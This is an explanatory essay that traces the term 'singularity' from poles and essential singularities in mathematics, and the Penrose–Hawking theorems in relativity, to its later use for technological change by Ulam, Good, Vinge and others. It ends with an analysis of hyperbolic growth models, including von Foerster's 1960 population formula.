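# The Technological Singularity: From a Term in Physics to a Claim About Human Affairs

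## What a singularity is in mathematics and physics

The technological singularity is a hypothetical time at which technology changes so fast, or machines become so capable, that human decisions, institutions and habits cannot continue in their present form. People have used the word this way since the 1950s. It comes from mathematics and the physics of gravity, where a singularity marks the place at which a formula or a theory of spacetime breaks down. Comparing the two uses requires understanding the older one first, which is narrower than the popular picture of an infinitely dense point.

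### Poles and essential singularities

Mathematicians call a point singular when a function or an equation stops being defined or well behaved there. A simple example is 1/x, which is well behaved everywhere except at x = 0. The function equals 1,000 at x = 0.001 and a million at x = one millionth, but it has no value at zero, because no number multiplied by zero gives one. Replacing x with T − t, the time remaining until a finite date T, gives 1/(T − t), which grows without bound as t approaches T.

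The singularity of 1/x at zero is a pole, which is a well-behaved kind of singularity. If x can be any complex number, it can approach zero from any direction in a plane. The size of a function with a pole at zero grows without limit from every direction, and multiplying the function by a high enough power of x removes the singularity. For 1/x, multiplying by x is enough, since the product is 1, while 1/x⁶ needs a factor of x⁶. Knowing this power is enough to know roughly how the function behaves as x approaches zero.

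Multiplying by a power of x cannot remove an essential singularity at x = 0. The standard example is e^(1/x). As x approaches zero through the positive numbers, this function grows faster than any pole. Through the negative numbers it shrinks to zero, and along the imaginary axis its value keeps circling the origin at distance 1. The French mathematician Émile Picard proved that in any neighbourhood of an essential singularity, a function takes every complex value infinitely often, with at most one exception. For e^(1/x) the exception is zero. To get the value 5, for example, 1/x must equal ln 5 + 2πin for some integer n. Each n gives a solution, and the solutions approach zero as n grows. The function's value is therefore almost impossible to predict just from knowing that x is near an essential singularity, whereas near a pole it is sure to be very large.

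### Faults in the coordinates and faults in the geometry

General relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, treats gravity as the curvature of spacetime. To calculate, physicists assign coordinates to points in spacetime, and these coordinates can fail even where the geometry is sound. For example, longitude fails at the North Pole, where all the meridians meet. The pole has no single longitude, and a traveller who crosses it sees her longitude jump by 180 degrees. Physicists call this kind of failure a coordinate singularity, and changing coordinates removes it.

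The first black hole solution contains a singularity that comes only from the choice of coordinates. Karl Schwarzschild's formula for the spacetime around a spherical mass M includes the factor 1 − r_s/r, where r_s = 2GM/c² is now known as the Schwarzschild radius, G is Newton's constant and c is the speed of light. At r = r_s, one term of the formula vanishes and another becomes infinite. Senovilla and Garfinkle (2014) recount in *The 1965 Penrose singularity theorem* that the Belgian cosmologist Georges Lemaître found coordinates that run smoothly through this radius and called the infinity there a "fictitious singularity". Arthur Eddington had found other such coordinates in 1924. Confusion nevertheless lasted almost another forty years, and in 1939 Einstein published an argument that matter could never contract to this radius. The same year, J. Robert Oppenheimer and Hartland Snyder calculated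 that a collapsing ball of dust would reach it in a finite time by the dust's own clocks.

One way to tell the two kinds of fault apart is to compute a number that comes out the same in every coordinate system. For Schwarzschild's solution a convenient one is the curvature measure

K = 48G²M²/(c⁴r⁶).

Since r_s² = 4G²M²/c⁴, K equals 12r_s²/r⁶. At the Schwarzschild radius it is 12/r_s⁴, which is finite. As r goes to zero, K grows without limit, like a pole of order six. No change of coordinates can remove this divergence, because K does not depend on coordinates. Physicists call this a curvature singularity.

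The curvature at the horizon need not even be large. A black hole of one solar mass has a Schwarzschild radius of about 3 kilometres. One of a billion solar masses has a radius a billion times greater, so K at its horizon is 10³⁶ times smaller. For someone two metres tall falling feet first, the difference in pull between head and feet would be about two billion times the Earth's surface gravity at the smaller black hole's horizon and about two billionths of it at the larger one's.

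That edge is the event horizon, the boundary of the region from which no signal can reach a distant observer. Popular writing often confuses it with the singularity. A person who falls through the horizon notices nothing there, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Singularities and Black Holes* (2009, revised 2025) stresses that no local measurement could locate it. An event lies inside the horizon if light from it never gets out, so the horizon's position today depends on what falls in in the future. To a distant observer, the falling person's clock appears to slow down without limit, and her light reddens until no instrument can detect it.

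### Why the definition speaks of paths that end

Neither infinite density nor infinite curvature is an adequate definition of a singularity. Schwarzschild's solution has a singularity but contains no matter, so its density is zero everywhere. A singularity is not a place in spacetime either, because spacetime includes only points where the geometry is well defined. Infinite curvature is a slightly better criterion, but Senovilla and Garfinkle list singular spacetimes in which every coordinate-independent measure of curvature is zero. The forces an observer feels can also depend on how she moves. In some spacetimes, unbounded tidal forces tear one traveller apart, while another who brakes and accelerates in the right way approaches the same limit unharmed.

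Physicists instead define singularities by the paths that particles, light rays and observers trace through spacetime. A spacetime is singular if at least one such path ends after a finite stretch and cannot be continued. An astronaut on such a path would never age past a certain moment. The definition applies only to spacetimes that cannot be extended, because paths can also end where a region has simply been left out, as lines on a sheet of paper end at a hole cut in it. Those paths can be continued by restoring the missing region.

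Even this definition is imperfect. An observer who accelerates without limit can follow a path that ends even in flat, empty spacetime, which has no singularity, so the definition has to exclude such paths. But counting only freely falling paths misses an example due to the physicist Robert Geroch, in which all of those paths go on forever but a rocket with a finite amount of fuel can follow one that ends. The most widely accepted fix uses a technical notion of length, and the philosopher John Earman calls it the "semiofficial" definition. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, no version is entirely satisfactory. The free-fall criterion is enough for the main theorems, though, which show that some freely falling paths are incomplete.

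### What Penrose and Hawking proved

In *Gravitational Collapse and Space-Time Singularities*, the mathematician Roger Penrose (1965) showed that irregularities in collapsing matter would not prevent a singularity. Until then, one could still hope that singularities resulted only from idealised assumptions. In the idealised case, dust falls exactly inwards from all sides and piles up at the centre, and it seemed that a little irregularity might make it miss.

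His new idea was the trapped surface. Take a sphere and let it flash, sending one front of light outwards and another inwards. Normally the outgoing front grows and the ingoing one shrinks. In a strong enough gravitational field both shrink, and then the surface is trapped. The condition is an inequality, so small irregularities do not upset it. Penrose then showed that five assumptions contradict one another:

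- spacetime is a smooth manifold with a consistent distinction between past and future;
- every light ray can continue into the future without end;
- there is an initial "instant" of infinite extent whose data fix everything that follows, which specialists call a non-compact Cauchy surface;
- local energy is never negative;
- a trapped surface exists.

The proof has two parts, one about focusing and one about shape. Let θ be the rate at which a front of light expands and λ the distance along its rays, suitably measured. If energy is never negative, gravity can only pull rays together, and the equation for θ reduces to dθ/dλ ≤ −θ²/2. On a trapped surface θ starts at some negative value θ₀, and by the inequality it must then reach minus infinity by λ = 2/|θ₀| at the latest. (The limiting solution is another curve of the 1/x type.) This infinity marks where the rays cross, as they do behind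 a lens. Rays can cross this way in flat spacetime too, so the infinity is not itself the singularity.

The contradiction comes from the shape of the boundary of the region that signals from the trapped surface can reach. Neighbouring rays leave this boundary once they cross, so it consists of finite pieces of ray and closes up on itself like the surface of a ball. Traced back to the initial instant, it would have to cover the whole of an infinite space, which a finite closed surface cannot do. The five assumptions therefore cannot all be true, and if the other four are, the assumption that light rays never end must be false.

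Penrose concluded that inside such a collapsing object, either energy becomes negative somewhere, Einstein's equations fail, spacetime is incomplete, or the concept of spacetime loses its meaning at very high curvature, perhaps because of quantum effects. He added that the choice among them was partly a matter of attitude.

Five years later Hawking and Penrose (1970) removed the need for a Cauchy surface. Their theorem assumes a stronger focusing condition, which applies to massive particles as well as light. It also assumes that every path meets some tidal force not perfectly aligned with it, and that no path loops back into its own past. Under these assumptions, incompleteness follows from any one of a trapped surface, a universe whose space is finite and closed, or a point whose light cone starts to reconverge. The last two apply to cosmology, and the theorem became the main argument that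 an expanding universe has a singular beginning. But inflation, the burst of very rapid early expansion that many cosmologists postulate, violates the focusing condition, so researchers later had to prove separate theorems for that case.

The singularity theorems prove less than their name suggests. *Light Rays, Singularities, and All That* (2019), a review of the methods, traces the name to a presumption that rays generally end because the curvature becomes infinite, as in Schwarzschild's solution. Rays can also end where the curvature is finite. *Penrose's singularity theorem and the Kerr space-time* (2025) works through the rotating black hole, which Roy Kerr described in 1963. In the part of that spacetime to which the theorem applies, rays end but the curvature stays finite. If the spacetime is extended further, infinite curvature appears, but the theorem's assumptions no longer hold.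 Senovilla and Garfinkle note that mathematicians can prove that the curvature along a path that ends grows no faster than the inverse square of the time remaining, but cannot say in general whether it becomes infinite. Penrose also did not prove that black holes form. As Landsman (2022) emphasises, a trapped surface guarantees a path that ends, but not a horizon around it.

### A singularity that lies in the future

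In a non-rotating black hole, the singularity is a moment in time, although diagrams usually show it as a place at the centre. Outside the horizon, the factor 1 − r_s/r in Schwarzschild's formula is positive, and r measures distance from the hole. Inside, the factor is negative and r and t exchange roles, so r behaves as a time. Moving towards smaller r then means moving forward in time, so every path inside the horizon reaches the singularity at r = 0, and a rocket engine cannot prevent this. An infalling traveller cannot see the singularity in advance, because it lies in her future and light reaches her only from her past.

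The geometry also limits her time between the horizon and the singularity to at most πGM/c³, which is about 15 microseconds for a black hole of one solar mass and a little over four hours for one of a billion. In an idealised rotating black hole, however, the singularity lies off to one side in space, and a traveller could in principle avoid it. Physicists suspect that this interior is unstable and that real black holes do not contain it.

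### The breakdown of predictability

The laws of physics, as physicists now write them, assume that spacetime exists. They describe how fields and particles change from one point to the next, so they don't apply where there are no points. In 1976, Stephen Hawking called this a great crisis for physics because "One does not know what will come out of a singularity" (quoted in Romero, 2026, *Spacetime singularities and incompleteness*).

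Hawking's argument went beyond the lack of a law at the singularity. Two years earlier he had shown that black holes radiate like warm bodies and slowly lose mass. In his picture, particles appear in pairs near the horizon; one falls in and the other may escape. An observer outside knows only the hole's mass, spin and charge, and Hawking proposed that the hole emits every combination of particles compatible with those three numbers with equal probability. Part of the information about what fell in is then lost. In ordinary quantum mechanics, a complete description of a system at one time determines a complete description later, and only the outcomes of measurements are left to chance. In Hawking's scheme even the complete description is lost, leaving only a list of possible states and their probabilities. He regarded this as a new limit on prediction, in addition to the uncertainty principle,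 and denied that it came from not yet having the right theory.

This claim met strong resistance, and Hawking himself changed his mind. His short paper *Information Preservation and Weather Forecasting for Black Holes* (2014) proposed that collapse never produces a true event horizon behind which information disappears, only an apparent one. So his 1976 argument for a permanent limit was serious, but the limit is not established physics.

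A singularity that no event horizon covers is called "naked." It would be visible from outside, and since no law governs what happens there, anything might emerge from it. Earman's examples are old socks and televisions showing Nixon speeches. In 1969 Penrose conjectured that every singularity from a realistic collapse forms behind an event horizon, which is now called the weak cosmic censorship conjecture. If it holds, the breakdown of physics inside a black hole does not affect physics outside. The strong version concerns whether initial data determine the whole of spacetime, including the inside of black holes.

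Neither version has been proved in general relativity. Researchers have found counterexamples to successive formulations of the weak conjecture, and much of the debate is about which counterexamples are physically realistic. Results since 2017 suggest that some formulations of the strong version are false. *A Quantum Weak Cosmic Censorship and Its Proof* (2026) claims to prove a version for gravity with quantum matter, stated in terms of entropy. Even if the proof is correct, it does not settle the classical conjecture.

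### Whether real singularities exist

Most physicists read a singularity as a sign that the theory is incomplete, and there are precedents for this view. In Newton's theory the gravitational energy near a point particle goes to minus infinity, in classical electromagnetism a point electron has singular equations of motion, and in the ray theory of light the brightness at a focus is infinite. Each theory leaves out something that matters at short distances, such as the fact that light is a wave, and no one supposes that the infinities exist in nature.

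Romero makes the point through logic. He argues that Penrose's theorem is about models, meaning particular solutions of Einstein's equations, and proves that certain models do not cover everything. He compares it with Gödel's incompleteness theorems in mathematics and objects to talk of singularities as things that form or emit. He seems right about the language, but an incomplete model may still accurately describe a world that is itself incomplete, and a minority, including Earman, has been willing to accept what general relativity implies here. The stronger reason for doubt is physical. Close to r = 0, the curvature becomes so great that quantum effects should matter, and general relativity does not include them.

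Two lines of research, both with new results since 2025, point to opposite answers about what happens when physicists add the missing physics. One tries to remove the singularity by changing the equations of gravity. Since the 1960s, physicists have described "regular" black holes, which have a horizon and a smooth core, but mostly without a theory that would produce them. More recent theories do produce them, by adding to Einstein's equations an infinite series of terms in increasingly high powers of the curvature. *Regular black holes from Oppenheimer-Snyder collapse* (2025) applies an existing theory of this kind to a collapsing star of dust and shows that the star never becomes singular. A finite number of the added terms is not enough to remove the singularity. The original theories of this kind work only in more than four dimensions. In *Regular black hole formation in four-dimensional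 non-polynomial gravities*, Bueno, Cano and colleagues (2025) constructed versions for the four dimensions of actual spacetime and again found that regular black holes form from dust stars and thin shells.

These are real advances, but the collapses are perfectly spherical, a simplification that Penrose set out to remove in 1965, and no experiment favours the added terms. Penrose's theorem is essentially a result in geometry, and *The influence of Penrose's singularity theorem in General Relativity* (2022) points out that it does not depend on Einstein's equations. A regular black hole with a trapped surface inside must therefore violate one of the theorem's other assumptions, whatever theory it comes from.

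The other line of work strengthens the theorems. Quantum fields can have negative energy in places, so Penrose's energy condition fails in the real world, and for a long time this seemed the obvious way to avoid singularities. In 2013 the physicist Aron Wall ruled out much of this escape by using a different premise, the generalised second law, according to which the entropy of matter outside a black hole plus an entropy proportional to the area of its horizon never decreases. *Constraints on the resolution of spacetime singularities* (2025) explains that under this law a quantum version of a trapped surface again implies a singularity. Wall's proof holds only where quantum corrections to gravity are very small. Later work removed that restriction, and two 2026 papers extended the result further. *A Quantum Singularity Theorem for the Evaporating Black Hole* drops the requirement that data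 at one instant fix the whole of spacetime, which a black hole that evaporates completely may not meet. *Entropy Obstruction to Closed Semiclassical Bounces* extends the argument to universes whose space is finite, which bears on the hope that a collapsing universe might bounce and expand again.

If the generalised second law is true, quantum matter alone does not keep the paths from ending. But all these theorems still assume a spacetime in which light rays follow a definite course. A full quantum theory of gravity might not have such a spacetime. This is the fourth way of avoiding a singularity that Penrose listed in 1965, and it remains open. Observations are unlikely to settle the question soon, because the gravitational waves and radio images that astronomers have collected since 2015 come from outside the horizon, and nobody has a way to get data from inside it.

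## How the word came to be applied to human history

Writers have borrowed the word "singularity" for human affairs at least three times. Maxwell took it from the study of unstable systems in the 1870s, Ulam probably took it from complex analysis in the 1950s, and Vinge took it from black holes in the 1980s. Each meant something different by it. Between Maxwell and Ulam, the historian Henry Adams developed a theory that history was accelerating toward a final date, but he did not use the word.

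### Maxwell's singular points

The physicist James Clerk Maxwell delivered his essay on determinism and free will in Cambridge on 11 February 1873. He called a system stable if an infinitely small change in its present state makes only an infinitely small change later, and unstable if such a change can make a finite difference within a finite time. Nobody can predict an unstable system from approximate knowledge of its present state. His examples of instability range from physical events to social ones: a rock balanced on a "singular point" of a mountainside, a spark that kindles a forest, a spore that blights potatoes, and a little word that starts a war.

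The term had a mathematical background. In a later letter to the scientist Francis Galton, which the website Information Philosopher reproduces, Maxwell recommended a book by Joseph Boussinesq, who defended free will by means of "singular solutions" of the equations of motion. The equation dx/dt = √x shows how such solutions work. If x starts at zero, it can stay there forever. It can also stay there until some moment c and then grow as (t − c)²/4, and the equation does not fix c. The law holds at every instant and still leaves open what happens. (The balanced rock is a milder case, because the law does determine where it rolls, but no one can measure its position exactly enough to say.)

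Maxwell's singular points are common. He thought that the higher a being's rank, the more of them it has, and that all great human achievements depend on using them when they occur. They are also isolated, so most of life remains predictable. For example, statistics can forecast the behaviour of crowds, and people of settled character usually act as expected. Maxwell's argument does not concern technology or acceleration, and he did not expect one singular point for the whole of humanity. His essay resembles later uses of the word only in linking a singularity to a failure of prediction.

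### Henry Adams and the limit of thought

Henry Adams, an American historian, contributed the idea of acceleration. In *A Law of Acceleration* (1904), a chapter of his autobiography, he measured the progress of society by its use of coal. He estimated that the power obtained from the world's coal had doubled about every ten years between 1840 and 1900, partly because a ton yielded three or four times as much power in 1900 as in 1840. He checked this rate against the power of ocean steamers. In 1905 a passenger could hire 30,000 horsepower to cross the ocean. Halving that figure every ten years gives 234 horsepower for 1835, which Adams considered accurate enough.

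Doubling every ten years is exponential growth, which multiplies power about a thousandfold in a century but never reaches infinity. Adams was more worried about whether people could keep up. He believed that the average mind could no longer understand science by 1850, and that if complexity went on doubling, even mathematics would soon fail. He thought teachers in 1900 could prepare students for 2000 only by teaching them to react. One more generation at this pace would "require a new social mind", he wrote, and although the human mind had coped with every change so far, "it would need to jump".

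Five years later, in *The Rule of Phase Applied to History*, Adams tried to calculate when this would happen. He dated the essay 1 January 1909, and it appeared after his death in *The Degradation of the Democratic Dogma*. He took the idea of a phase from the physicist Willard Gibbs, whose phase rule describes when forms of a substance, such as ice, water and steam, can exist together. Adams supposed that human thought also passes through phases, and that the length of each in years is the square root of the length of the one before. A Religious Phase of 90,000 years ended around 1600, and a Mechanical Phase of 300 years followed it. The Electric Phase would last about seventeen and a half years, until 1917, and the Ethereal Phase about four, which would "bring Thought to the limit of its possibilities in the year 1921".

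Adams allowed that the Mechanical Phase might last another hundred years, or 400 in total. The square root of 400 is 20 and the square root of 20 is about 4.5, so the limit would then fall around 2025. Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, a study of the assumptions behind AI forecasts, credit him with predicting that progress would resemble "a straight line to infinity" by or before 2025. This combines two separate passages, since Adams used the phrase for the twentieth century as a whole and 2025 was his fallback date.

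The formula is flawed, first because its results depend on the unit of time. Three hundred years is 3,600 months, and the square root of 3,600 is 60, so counting in months gives an Electric Phase of five years instead of seventeen. Repeated square roots also approach one, not zero. After the four-year phase would come phases of about 2 years, 1.4 years and 1.2 years, levelling off at about a year. For infinitely many phases to fit before a finite date, their lengths would have to shrink towards zero fast enough, for instance by halving each time. Adams reached a limit in 1921 only because he stopped counting there. The same is true of the "infinity" in his speeds, for which he gave the phases illustrative values of 6, 36 and 1,296. The next value would be 1,296 squared, or about 1.7 million, which is finite even though it would look vertical on a graph drawn to the earlier scale.

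It is not clear how much of this Adams believed. In *Adams's Quest for the Unity of Knowledge*, Shaddox reports that critics have not been receptive to the theory and that some think Adams did not intend readers to take it seriously. Adams left the real formula to physicists and was undecided about what would follow the limit. Thought might settle into a long stationary period like the one John Stuart Mill had expected, or, if people came to control forces on a cosmic scale, the result might be as surprising as water turning to steam.

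### Ulam's sentence

Most histories of the singularity begin with one sentence in *John von Neumann* (1958), a memoir by the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam. Von Neumann, who had died the year before, had worked on set theory, quantum mechanics, game theory and computer design, and Ulam had been his friend for 25 years. Ulam recalled a conversation about the "ever accelerating progress of technology and changes in the mode of human life", which he wrote seemed to be nearing "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which "human affairs, as we know them, could not continue".

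This sentence is Ulam's summary of a conversation, though writers often quote it as von Neumann's own statement. Ulam put quotation marks around von Neumann's words in the preceding sentence but not in this one. The word "singularity" may have been von Neumann's, or Ulam may have supplied it when he wrote the memoir. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) correctly introduced the sentence as a paraphrase, but a few lines later he wrote that von Neumann "even uses the term singularity".

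The sentence before it also affects the meaning. Ulam had been describing von Neumann's fear that civilisation might come to value abstract science less, and quoted him as saying that "the interests of humanity may change" and that entirely different things might occupy people's minds. After that remark, "human affairs, as we know them" suggests the things people do and care about, including mathematics. Ulam did not mention intelligent machines, a growth curve or a date, and he wrote only of an "appearance" of approaching a singularity. This fits von Neumann's 1955 essay *Can We Survive Technology?*, in which his concern was political, not that machines would outthink people.

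In complex analysis, an "essential singularity" is a point, such as zero for e^(1/x), near which a function takes almost every value. On the next page of the memoir, Ulam used another term from the subject when he wrote that von Neumann's knowledge of history shaped his view of the future through "a sort of analytic continuation". Analytic continuation extends a function beyond the region where it was first defined. For example, the series 1 + x + x² + … has a finite sum only when the absolute value of x is less than 1. There it equals 1/(1 − x), a formula that also gives values for every other x except 1, where the function has a singularity. The function's values in a small region determine all the values that continuation can reach, but no continuation gives a value at the singularity itself.

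A historian who knows the past in enough detail might extend it into the future, as a mathematician extends a function, until he reaches a singularity. Ulam recalled that when von Neumann tried this, most of his guesses about the events leading to the Second World War, and about the war itself, were "amazingly correct". But von Neumann wrongly considered another calamity extremely likely almost immediately after the war. Ulam suspected that he had taken too purely rational a view, perhaps under the influence of game theory.

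This suggests that the word was first borrowed for technological change from mathematics, not from the physics of gravity. The dates also support this, since Penrose published his singularity theorem in 1965 and "black hole" became a common phrase only in the late 1960s. But the evidence is not conclusive. Physicists in the 1950s already spoke of the "Schwarzschild singularity", meaning the horizon, and Einstein had written his 1939 paper about it while he was von Neumann's colleague at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton. Von Neumann had also worked for years on shock waves, where smooth solutions to the equations of flow break down. Ulam may also have used "essential" loosely, as an ordinary English word.

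If he meant the term exactly, it does not imply that anything becomes infinite, since e^(1/x) grows without limit from one side of zero but not from the other. A mathematician who wanted to describe technology growing without bound could have called the point a pole. This is some evidence against reading runaway growth into the sentence, but it is not strong, because it rests on one adjective in a recollected conversation.

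### Good's explosion and Vinge's black hole

The idea that machines would cause the break came from I. J. Good, a British statistician, who set it out in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1966), which many writers date to 1965. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so this machine could design better machines than people can, and those could design better ones still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". He added that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

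Good described a feedback loop rather than a curve. He concluded that machines would leave human intelligence far behind, which requires their ability to go well beyond ours but not to become infinite. He used the word "explosion", not "singularity".

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer, connected the word "singularity" with greater-than-human intelligence. By his own account, he made the connection on a scientific panel in 1982, when it occurred to him that if people ever created an intelligence equal to their own, things would soon be very different and "in some sense unknowable", because the creative impetus would no longer be human. He published the idea in a column of about 900 words in *Omni* magazine in January 1983. Vinge lists the column as "My first in-print fling at the Singularity" in *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*, and it is the earliest citation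 in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's entry for *Singularity*.

In the column he predicted that people would soon create intelligences greater than their own. He thought history would then reach "a kind of singularity", as impenetrable as "the knotted space-time at the center of a black hole", and people would no longer be able to understand the world. He concluded that novelists could no longer write realistic stories about an interstellar future, and that anyone setting a story more than a century ahead would need a nuclear war in between to keep the world intelligible.

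Vinge seems to have arrived at the word independently of Ulam. In a 2001 *Locus* interview, excerpted in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction, he mentioned the von Neumann passage as one of the precursors he looked at for a talk in 1992 or 1993, ten years after the *Omni* column. The interview does not rule out that he had seen it earlier, but in 1983 he made a comparison with a black hole and did not refer to complex analysis. If this is right, many histories trace the word from von Neumann to Vinge through a connection that Vinge himself made only afterwards.

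In 2001 Vinge said that von Neumann's notion was "not quite the same thing" as his own, because von Neumann expected progress itself to make the situation unknowable, whereas Vinge thought the fundamental reason was the creation of something smarter than people. Vinge was right about the difference in cause, but he had read his own conclusion into the older text. Ulam wrote that human affairs could not continue as we know them, not that nobody could know what would come next.

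Vinge had been even firmer in 1993, when he quoted Good's argument at length and called superhumanity "the essence of the Singularity". He thought that without it, ordinary progress would only produce more technology than people would ever properly absorb. But a society that cannot absorb its own technology is close to what Ulam described.

### From the centre of the black hole to its edge

Other people used the word more loosely almost from the start. In a 1989 story by Marc Stiegler in the magazine *Analog*, a character explains Singularity as a time when technology changes so fast that the effort to keep up "will overwhelm us". The character credits the idea to Vinge, but intelligence is not part of this definition. By 1994 the magazine *Science Fiction Eye* was making fun of people who talked excitedly about the Singularity and who thought it pointless to work in "doomed" industries such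 as microelectronics.

Vinge referred to the singularity at the centre of a black hole, but he described a barrier that people cannot see past, which fits the event horizon better. Some writers kept the two terms separate. A page of the Long Now Foundation, an organisation that promotes long-term thinking, explains both, quotes Hawking on the breakdown of prediction at the singularity, and credits Vinge with applying the metaphor to human events. Others merged them, as in ArtsJournal's *When Technology Is Smarter Than We Are*, where a summary of Vinge's 1993 essay says he compared the moment to "the singularity at the edge of a black hole", which puts the singularity at the horizon.

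Sam Altman, the chief executive of the AI company OpenAI, has used both "singularity" and "event horizon". In January 2025 he posted that he was "near the singularity; unclear which side". The phrase suits an event horizon, which someone could cross without noticing, better than a gravitational singularity, which has no known other side. In his June 2025 essay *The Gentle Singularity*, he wrote that humanity was already past the event horizon and that the takeoff, meaning the rapid rise of machine intelligence, had begun. Here the horizon means a point of no return, which differs from Vinge's idea because people who cannot go back may still be able to foresee what comes next. In July 2026 Altman said that "we are now in the singularity", applying the word to a period people were already living through rather than to the impenetrable transition Vinge had imagined. He described it as part of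 one exponential curve without a decisive tipping point.

### Three claims under one word

People have used the word "singularity" for at least three claims. The growth reading is that some measure of technology follows a curve that rises without limit as it approaches a finite date. The prediction reading is that people today cannot foresee events beyond some date, usually because minds greater than theirs will shape those events. The practice reading is that change becomes too fast for human decisions, institutions and habits to continue in their present form.

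The growth reading has the weakest support in the early texts. Adams came closest in 1909, but his formula does not reach infinity. Ulam's "ever accelerating progress" could describe a curve that does, but ordinary exponential growth also accelerates forever. Fisher and Severini write that the term originally stood for the point where exponential progress approaches "something resembling a vertical limit". Ulam's sentence does not contain that idea, and an exponential curve has no vertical limit.

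Vinge's column is the main source for the reading of the singularity as a limit on prediction. In a remark that Elon University reproduces, he later said he chose the word because "things are completely unknowable beyond that point." Maxwell also connected singular points with failed prediction, but he blamed imprecise knowledge of the present, and the failures he described were local.

The practice reading is the most literal interpretation of Ulam. It also fits Stiegler's character in 1989 and Adams, who thought in 1904 that wireless telegraphy or airships might require rebuilding society.

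None of these claims implies the others. Unlimited growth can be perfectly predictable, because anyone who knows that a quantity follows 1/(T − t) can calculate its value at every moment before T. Maxwell's rock is unpredictable, but nothing about it is growing. A mining town can know years ahead when its mine will close and still be unable to go on living as it did.

In 2007, Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist and the founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, distinguished three schools of thought about the singularity. The "accelerating change" school, whose best-known member is the inventor Ray Kurzweil, holds that technology speeds up along a smooth curve that people can extrapolate. The "event horizon" school follows Vinge, and the "intelligence explosion" school follows Good. Yudkowsky argued that the schools' claims conflict, although people often treated them as one.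 Kurzweil extends today's trends smoothly past the arrival of superhuman minds, whereas Vinge thought that future unknowable and Good expected a sudden jump.

Yudkowsky's schools only partly match the three readings. The event horizon school corresponds to the prediction reading. The accelerating change school makes a weaker claim than the growth reading, because the curves its members draw are mostly exponential and never become infinite. An intelligence explosion is a possible cause of runaway growth, unpredictability, the collapse of existing practices, or all three. No school corresponds to the practice reading, even though it is the closest to what Ulam wrote in 1958.

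## Growth curves that reach infinity at a finite date

The growth reading is the only one of the three that takes the form of an equation. Its curve rises without limit as it approaches a finite date. Researchers have been comparing such equations with data since 1960. Showing that progress is faster than exponential would not be enough to support the growth reading, because some curves that eventually overtake every exponential still have a finite value on every date.

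### One equation, several kinds of growth

Let A be the size of something that contributes to its own growth, such as a population, a stock of knowledge or the ability of a machine. A simple model is

dA/dt = kA^r,

where dA/dt is the rate at which A grows, k is a constant, and r measures how strongly that rate depends on the present size of A. If r = 0, A grows by the same amount every year. If r = 1, doubling A doubles its rate of growth, and the result is exponential growth, A = A₀e^(kt), where A₀ is the starting value. An exponential quantity doubles at regular intervals forever.

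If r is greater than 1, doubling A more than doubles its rate of growth. The solution is then

A^(1−r) = A₀^(1−r) − (r − 1)kt.

The exponent 1 − r is negative, so the left side shrinks towards zero as A grows. The right side reaches zero at a finite time,

t* = A₀^(1−r)/((r − 1)k),

and at that time A is infinite. Jafari, Ozcinar and Anbarjafari (2025), in *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity*, use the same expression as the latest possible date for a singularity when AI capability grows at least this fast.

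If r = 2, k = 0.01 per year and A = 1 at the start, the solution is the hyperbola A = 100/(100 − t). A reaches 2 at year 50, 4 at year 75 and 8 at year 87.5, so each doubling takes half the remaining time. It reaches 10 at year 90 and 100 at year 99, and becomes infinite at year 100. Exponential growth with the same k reaches only about 2.7 by then.

The date depends heavily on r, so predicting it this way requires knowing r very precisely. With the same k and start, r = 1.1 moves the singularity from year 100 to year 1,000, r = 1.01 moves it to year 10,000, and r = 1 removes it.

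Few people who use such equations expect anything to become infinite. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, a paper on the mathematics of self-improving AI, Ord (2026) is not sure that anyone in the field expects this. Researchers usually expect the equation to stop matching reality before t*, but they disagree about how much growth will happen first.

### The population formula that pointed to November 2026

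The best-known fit of a hyperbola to history is about people, not machines. In 1960 the physicist Heinz von Foerster and his colleagues Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot published *Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026* in the journal *Science*. They collected 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to 1958 and found that the formula

N = 1.79 × 10¹¹/(2026.87 − t)^0.99

matched them with a typical error of about 7 per cent. N is the population and t is the year. The exponent is so close to 1 that the formula is nearly 179 billion divided by the number of years left. The fit left an uncertainty of five and a half years either way, so the exact day was a joke. It was von Foerster's birthday, according to Yakovenko (2025), in *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions*.

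Von Foerster and his colleagues explained the curve by cooperation. In most species, crowding increases competition, which slows growth. People can communicate and form coalitions, so a larger population might be better at overcoming its environment, and growth per person would rise with population. They thought food would not be the limit, because technology had kept up with population for over a hundred generations, and wrote that our great-great-grandchildren "will be squeezed to death" instead.

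The date has now passed. The formula gives about 96 billion people for the start of 2025. The actual number that year was about 8.2 billion, according to United Nations figures in Zaccone, Tunstall and Ausubel (2026), *When will androids outnumber humans?*. The UN projects 9.7 billion for 2050 and a peak of 10.3 billion in 2084, as reported in Origo's *Két hét múlva világvége?* (2026). That article and UA.News' *Von Foerster's 2026 humanity collapse prediction did not come true* (2026) describe the predicted growth as exponential, but an exponential curve never reaches infinity at a finite date.

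Accounts of when the formula failed differ by more than thirty years. *Models of the World human population growth* (2009) puts the departure at 1960. *Global Population and Carrying Capacity in the Anthropocene* (Drozd-Rzoska, Sojecka and Rzoska, 2025) says the divergence became evident from the late 1970s. UA.News gives about 1993. Yet Umpleby's 1987 article in *Science* was called "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule", and the mathematician Brad Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, put population ahead of the formula as late as 1994.

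Most of the disagreement disappears once the growth rate and the total are considered separately. The formula's yearly growth rate is 0.99 divided by the number of years left, which gives 1.5 per cent in 1960, 2 per cent in 1977 and 3 per cent in 1994. Actual growth was about 2 per cent a year in the 1960s, so population rose above the curve. Growth then slowed, and by the late 1970s it was below the formula's rate, but the total stayed above the curve until the early 1990s. Someone who watched only the total would therefore have thought the formula was working for about fifteen years after growth had stopped following it.

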